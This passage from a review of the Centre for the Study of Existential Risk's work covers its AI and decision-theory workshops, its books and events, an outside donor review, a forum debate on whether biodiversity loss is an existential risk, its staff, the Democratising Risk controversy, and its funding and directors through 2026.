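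Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), tried to rebut many of the arguments for the slogan and suggested several ways a theory could use probabilities for one's own options. Wlodek Rabinowicz accepted that bets fail to measure these probabilities but denied that this makes them impossible, since belief and betting may be less closely linked than Ramsey supposed. His objection seems right as far as it goes. The table shows that bets can't measure these probabilities, but only someone who defines belief by betting has to conclude that the probabilities don't exist.

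### What the workshops produced

Liu and Price also ran a workshop series, Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence, for philosophers, decision theorists and AI researchers. The second workshop took place in Munich in July 2018. CSER promised a third for the following summer, and it took place in Canberra in August 2019. Liu, Price and Stephan Hartmann of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy later edited a special issue of the journal *Synthese* on the same theme.

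Avin's workshop on nuclear weapons and cybersecurity, Plutonium, Silicon and Carbon, met in September 2018. CSER had said only that a paper might follow. In 2019 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a chapter by Avin and the political theorist S. M. Amadae in a volume on AI and nuclear risk. They focused on the indirect dangers that arise when militaries and others add AI to systems at the edges of the nuclear enterprise. Avin had also spoken at SIPRI's workshop on the subject, so the chapter may have come as much from that meeting as from CSER's.

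The epistemic security workshops took longer to produce a result. Epistemic security means protecting a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and make informed decisions. Avin and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, began the series in October 2018 with a meeting on propaganda and information campaigns, and planned two more by January. Their joint report came out in 2020, too late for either of the 2019 reports to include it. Gavin Pearson, one of its authors, worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which may explain why CSER had named the laboratory among its workshop partners.

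SafeAI 2019 was a workshop at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, where researchers present technical work. CSER was one of several organisers, and the programme had more than twenty papers. Hernández-Orallo, who helped to steer the workshop series, lists further meetings in 2020, 2021 and 2022 and announced a fifth for 2023. He was also involved in a separate AI safety workshop that ran at another major conference every year from 2019 to 2024. Safety researchers evidently wanted somewhere to present their work at mainstream AI conferences, though CSER was only partly responsible for providing it.

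The plans for Generality and Intelligence went less smoothly. Ó hÉigeartaigh led the first meeting in October 2018, on how to judge progress in AI when researchers define generality in different ways. CFI and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab planned to hold the series over two years, alternating between Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts. CSER expected the next meeting in spring 2019 and later moved it to the summer, but the September 2019 report does not list it among the centre's events. CFI and MIT may still have held it without CSER.

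Research on the question continued, and in 2021 Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues published a way of measuring generality in people, animals and machines. Hernández-Orallo had been working on the subject for years, so the workshop was at most one influence on the paper.

### An outside review

In December 2018, a few weeks after CSER's report, Larks published a review for donors that compared each organisation's AI safety research that year with its budget. Larks found that CSER had produced more than before but called its choice of topics "eclectic".

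The description fits the AI papers, which range from the history of conference keywords to a puzzle about betting on oneself. Whether that is a fault depends on what one expects from CSER. Larks was advising people who wanted to reduce the risk from AI and gave less weight to strategic papers, because few recent ones had changed Larks's views. The three measurement papers are closer to strategy than to technical safety research, so they were unlikely to do well by this standard. CSER also studied pandemics, farming and disaster law, which were outside the review's main subject.

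Ó hÉigeartaigh replied in the comments with a list of 14 publications that Larks had left out, two more than CSER's headline count for the half-year. Even a careful reader could therefore badly underestimate the centre's output. The list did not address the complaint about focus, and more papers on more subjects could even have strengthened it. Larks had urged research groups to put all their published work on their websites, and a complete list on CSER's site would have made the omissions less likely.

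## Planned books and events, new staff and money

AI was only one of CSER's four research areas, and most of the plans in the 2018 report were about something else. Belfield promised four books in early 2019 and a year of events. Apart from the AI workshops, the plans turned out like this:

| Plan | Promised | Happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extremes* | Early 2019 | March 2019 | Published |
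| *Biological Extinction* | Early 2019 | By September 2019 | Published |
| *Time and the Generations* | Early 2019 | By September 2019 | Published |
| *Fukushima and the Law* | Early 2019 | No date | Still forthcoming in April 2022 |
| Ground Zero Earth exhibition | February–March 2019 | February–March 2019 | Work by five artists |
| Workshop on cost-benefit analysis of technological risk | Spring 2019 | June 2019, under another name | Discussion of methods |
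| Workshop on security and dual use | Summer 2019 | July 2019, under another name | Article in *Science* on the same theme |
| Biological Extinction symposium | Summer 2019 | No date | Missing from the September 2019 report |
| Horizon-scanning workshop | Autumn 2019 | October 2019 | Paper in *eLife* |
| Public lectures | At least six a year | 2019 | CSER named four |

All four books grew out of earlier lectures or workshops. Julius Weitzdörfer, a legal scholar at the centre, co-edited *Extremes* and *Fukushima and the Law*. Dasgupta, who chaired CSER's board, co-edited *Biological Extinction* and based *Time and the Generations* on lectures he had given at Columbia University. In it he asks how much economic activity the planet can support in the long run, and what that implies about how many people there should be.

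The book *Fukushima and the Law* seems to have stalled. Weitzdörfer moved to Harvard in 2019 and gave a talk there that autumn about the forthcoming book, to which 19 experts had contributed. According to the Belfer Center's *Fukushima and the Law*, 2.9 million claimants had by then won more than $85 billion in damages for the nuclear accident, in the largest liability case in history. Bälz (2022), in *Schriftenverzeichnis/ List of Publications*, still listed his chapter as forthcoming, and there is no sign that the book has come out since. Weitzdörfer changed universities twice while the litigation kept growing, which may have slowed the work.

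He has been at the FernUniversität in Hagen, a German distance-learning university, since September 2020. He recently won €362,000 to develop a course there called Existential Risks to Humanity. The university's Department of East Asian Law traces the project to his years of research at Cambridge.

Most of the events took place roughly when CSER had said they would, though two workshops changed their names. Simon Beard's meeting on cost-benefit analysis became Evaluating Extreme Technological Risks, where philosophers and economists discussed how to assess such risks at all. A workshop on the culture of science, planned by Sam Weiss Evans, a visiting researcher from Tufts University, became a meeting of about 40 biosecurity practitioners to work out how they could learn from one another's rules and safeguards. In 2020 Evans and colleagues argued in *Science* that governments should treat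 such measures as experiments and study the results.

The horizon-scanning workshop has the clearest result. Horizon scanning is a structured way of asking experts which coming developments deserve attention early. Luke Kemp, one of the researchers CSER hired in 2018, led the exercise on biological engineering. Participants suggested and scored issues, then discussed the highest-scoring ones and scored them again. *Bioengineering Horizon Scan 2020*, by Kemp and colleagues, presents the 20 issues that 38 participants chose. The issues include malicious uses of chemicals that act on the brain, the regulation of genomic data, and the use in farming of gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population.

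The symposium on biological extinction fared worse. In May 2019 CSER moved it from summer to "Summer/Autumn", and in September it did not mention the event, although the accompanying book had been published. CSER also listed fewer lectures than it had planned. The philosopher Onora O'Neill spoke in July 2019, and CSER scheduled three more speakers for October and November. It may have held other lectures that it did not list.

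### Whether biodiversity belongs in the field

Dasgupta's books were part of a larger project on nature and economics, which prompted the sharpest exchange in the forum comments on these reports. In May 2019 CSER listed as a highlight that the UK government had chosen him to lead a review of the economics of biodiversity. A reader asked what this had to do with existential risk. Belfield answered that biodiversity loss and sudden shifts in ecosystems contribute to it, and cited several sources, including Kareiva and Carranza's paper from the *Futures* issue.

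A forum user whom others called John thought the risk was negligible. He wrote that in the Eocene, which began about 56 million years ago, the world had thousands fewer genera than it has now, yet many new species appeared. At current extinction rates, he wrote, it would take at least 200 years to fall to that level. He also argued that ecosystems mostly decline gradually, which gives people time to notice and respond, and that ecosystem services depend on local relationships between species. For example, Polynesian settlers wiped out many species in Hawaii with almost no effect on ecosystem services elsewhere.

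John then quoted Kareiva and Carranza against Belfield. They had found little evidence for a global threshold of species loss that would endanger civilisation. Experiments showed that plots with fewer species were less productive, but this was far from catastrophic. They concluded that extinctions were ethical and spiritual losses, "but perhaps not an existential risk".

Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded much of this. He said CSER had no official position and he knew of nobody there who thought biodiversity loss would directly cause an existential catastrophe. His own view was close to Kareiva and Carranza's. He agreed that evidence for sudden ecosystem shifts was very limited, and said colleagues reviewing it had struggled to find enough. He defended a small amount of research because biodiversity loss might interact with climate change and other pressures, and nobody knew what the plausible worst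 case was. He did not think that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, should recommend conservation as a leading cause.

Belfield said that he had called ecosystem shifts a "contributor" and had not claimed that they could end humanity on their own. He said they might make societies less resilient or be the way another disaster did its damage. John replied that every political and economic problem is a risk factor in this sense. He said that the size of the risk was what mattered, and that he had seen no evidence that biodiversity loss was among the largest risks.

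The Eocene comparison is the weakest of John's arguments. It shows that a world with fewer kinds of organism can flourish. But people depend on particular crops, fisheries and pollinators, so a rapid fall in diversity could harm people even if the lower level itself was safe. His final point was much stronger, and neither Belfield nor Ó hÉigeartaigh answered it with an estimate. Their replies justify some research into whether the risk is serious, but they give less reason to present Dasgupta's appointment as a highlight of work on existential risk.

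John also feared that Dasgupta would distract officials from greater dangers. Ó hÉigeartaigh correctly expected Dasgupta to keep to the economic approach of his earlier work. In the final review, which the Treasury published in February 2021, Dasgupta treated nature as an asset that societies were running down.

### The people CSER hired

The 2018 report's headline about recruitment makes the team's growth look larger than it was. CSER had hired two postdoctoral researchers, but Belfield also recorded in the report that Adrian Currie had left in September for a lectureship at Exeter and that Tatsuya Amano would leave for Queensland in January. The report lists Currie and Amano under "New CSER Research Affiliates". It is also unclear who the new programme manager was. Belfield didn't name the recruit, and Simon Beard, who started in that role in April 2019, already worked at the centre.

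Kemp has had the most visible career of the newcomers. He came from climate policy and economic consulting, and soon began to study how civilisations collapse. In a 2019 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he argued that past collapses had often been quite mild but that a modern one would not be. He and Catherine Rhodes then surveyed international rules on catastrophic risks. They found clusters of regulation around nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, but mostly gaps around catastrophic uses of AI, asteroid impacts and super-volcanoes. CSER included their report in its early 2020 update. In 2022 he was lead author of *Climate Endgame*, which called for more research on the worst climate outcomes, and in 2025 he published *Goliath's Curse*, a book on the history and future of collapse.

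CSER hired Lauren Holt, a zoologist and ecologist, to work on biological risks, particularly threats from chronic disease. Holt, Rhodes and Lalitha Sundaram wrote about artificial diseases for the newspaper *Metro*. Holt also contributed to the horizon scan, and then worked with Asaf Tzachor on food.

Tzachor had come to study weaknesses in the global food system. In *The Future of Feed* (2019) he examined a system in Iceland that grows algae for animal feed under LED lights, using geothermal energy and captured carbon dioxide. He estimated that it needed less than one per cent of the land and fresh water that soybeans require. He was writing about sustainability, but the design is also relevant to a problem that Avin and colleagues had raised in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, because a farm that runs on artificial light and underground heat could keep working if dust darkened the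 sky. In 2021 Tzachor, Holt and Catherine Richards, whom CSER had hired in 2020, proposed in *Nature Food* growing algae, insects and fungal protein in closed systems to protect diets from shocks.

Zoe Cremer was a visiting student at CFI in 2018–19 and was never on CSER's staff. At CFI she worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Marta Halina on models of progress in AI. With Kemp, Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh, she also wrote the advice on AI governance that the UN panel singled out. In 2021 she and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way for experts to identify developments that would give early warning of major changes in AI.

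### *Democratising Risk*

In December 2021 Cremer and Kemp released *Democratising Risk*, a critique of their own field. Cremer was by then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. They used the term for a combination of transhumanism (the hope that technology will take people beyond their present limits), total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's decisions).

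Cremer and Kemp objected partly to how many researchers define an existential risk, as anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Applying that definition means deciding what humanity's potential is, and they thought the usual answer reflected the values of a small and unrepresentative group. They also thought that answer could be dangerous, because someone who believes the future could contain trillions of happy lives may accept extreme measures to protect it, such as worldwide surveillance.

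Cremer and Kemp also criticized existential risk researchers for mostly listing hazards, whereas disaster researchers also study how exposed and vulnerable people are. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to separate the study of how a catastrophe might happen from the ethics of extinction, recruit more varied people, and give the public more say over its policy proposals.

The objection about definitions applied less to CSER than to some other groups, because CSER defined its subject as extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and neither requires a theory of humanity's potential. Its researchers had also made similar complaints about method. One paper in the early 2020 update found that people in the field often quoted probabilities produced by applying the available methods poorly. A report for the Global Challenges Foundation called for less attention to single hazards.

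The response became almost as well known as the paper. Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some early readers had told them that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or did not dominate the field. According to Cremer, some of the same people then tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Some forum readers welcomed the paper, while others thought its arguments were weak and that this explained much of the hostility.

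Outsiders can't check what people said to Cremer in private, but the fear she described is plausible because centres like CSER paid most of their researchers from grants. There is some evidence, though, that CSER kept its support despite Kemp's criticism. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) records a $1 million grant to the centre, and the project summary lists *Climate Endgame*, which Kemp led, as an example of the centre's "agenda-setting" work.

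### Money and leadership

A starting point for testing Belfield's claim of "continued success in fundraising" is Larks's very rough estimate that CSER had a budget of $1 million and reserves for 1.25 years. On those numbers, the centre could have kept operating until about March 2020 without new income.

By then it was expanding. In September 2019 CSER announced that it had hired three research associates with outside money:

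- The Isaac Newton Trust was paying for a post on global justice and the governance of global risks until 2023.
- The Grantham Foundation was paying for three years of work on population, sustainability and environmental risk.
- The Templeton World Charity Foundation was covering most of a one-year post on responsible innovation.

In early 2020 CSER reported three more appointments to a new Templeton project, A Science of Global Risk, and up to four research posts on another grant that would last until August 2024. Lara Mani, one of the Templeton recruits, studied how to communicate risk. In 2022 she and Michael Cassidy published an article in *Nature* urging governments to prepare for huge volcanic eruptions.

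These grants support the claim of continued success, at least for the next few years. CSER did not say when it won each one, so they don't show which successes Belfield had in mind in November 2018. Almost all the money was for particular projects or posts with an end date. Such grants let a centre hire researchers, but it has to keep winning new ones.

Paying for a director was harder. In April 2019 Rhodes took over from Ó hÉigeartaigh as executive director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh became co-director. He was interim director by May 2023, when CSER (2023) announced that Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, would become director in July. Support from the Future of Life Institute allowed CSER to fund the post for five years. According to the project summary, CSER could not have recruited a director without this support.

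Connelly stayed for about a year and a half before returning to Columbia as a vice dean for AI. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) advertised for a successor for an initial term of one year. The centre hoped to make the position permanent, but only if its new master's course in Global Risk and Resilience succeeded. CSER did not explain what had happened to the rest of the five years' funding.

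S. M. Amadae, who had written the 2019 chapter on nuclear risk with Avin, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. Amadae was still director in May 2026. CSER is now part of that institute, and it has a doctoral programme as well as the master's course. It also has a project, supported by the government's research funding agency, to help the public and civil servants use research.

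The course has given the centre a reason to hire teachers. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* advertises a post starting by September 2026. It describes the course as "popular" and says that several recent appointments have strengthened CSER. Employers have reason to say such things when recruiting, and the university gave no student numbers. But teaching could give CSER a steadier claim on university support than it had in 2018, when it relied on one research grant after another, although the new post is still fixed-term.
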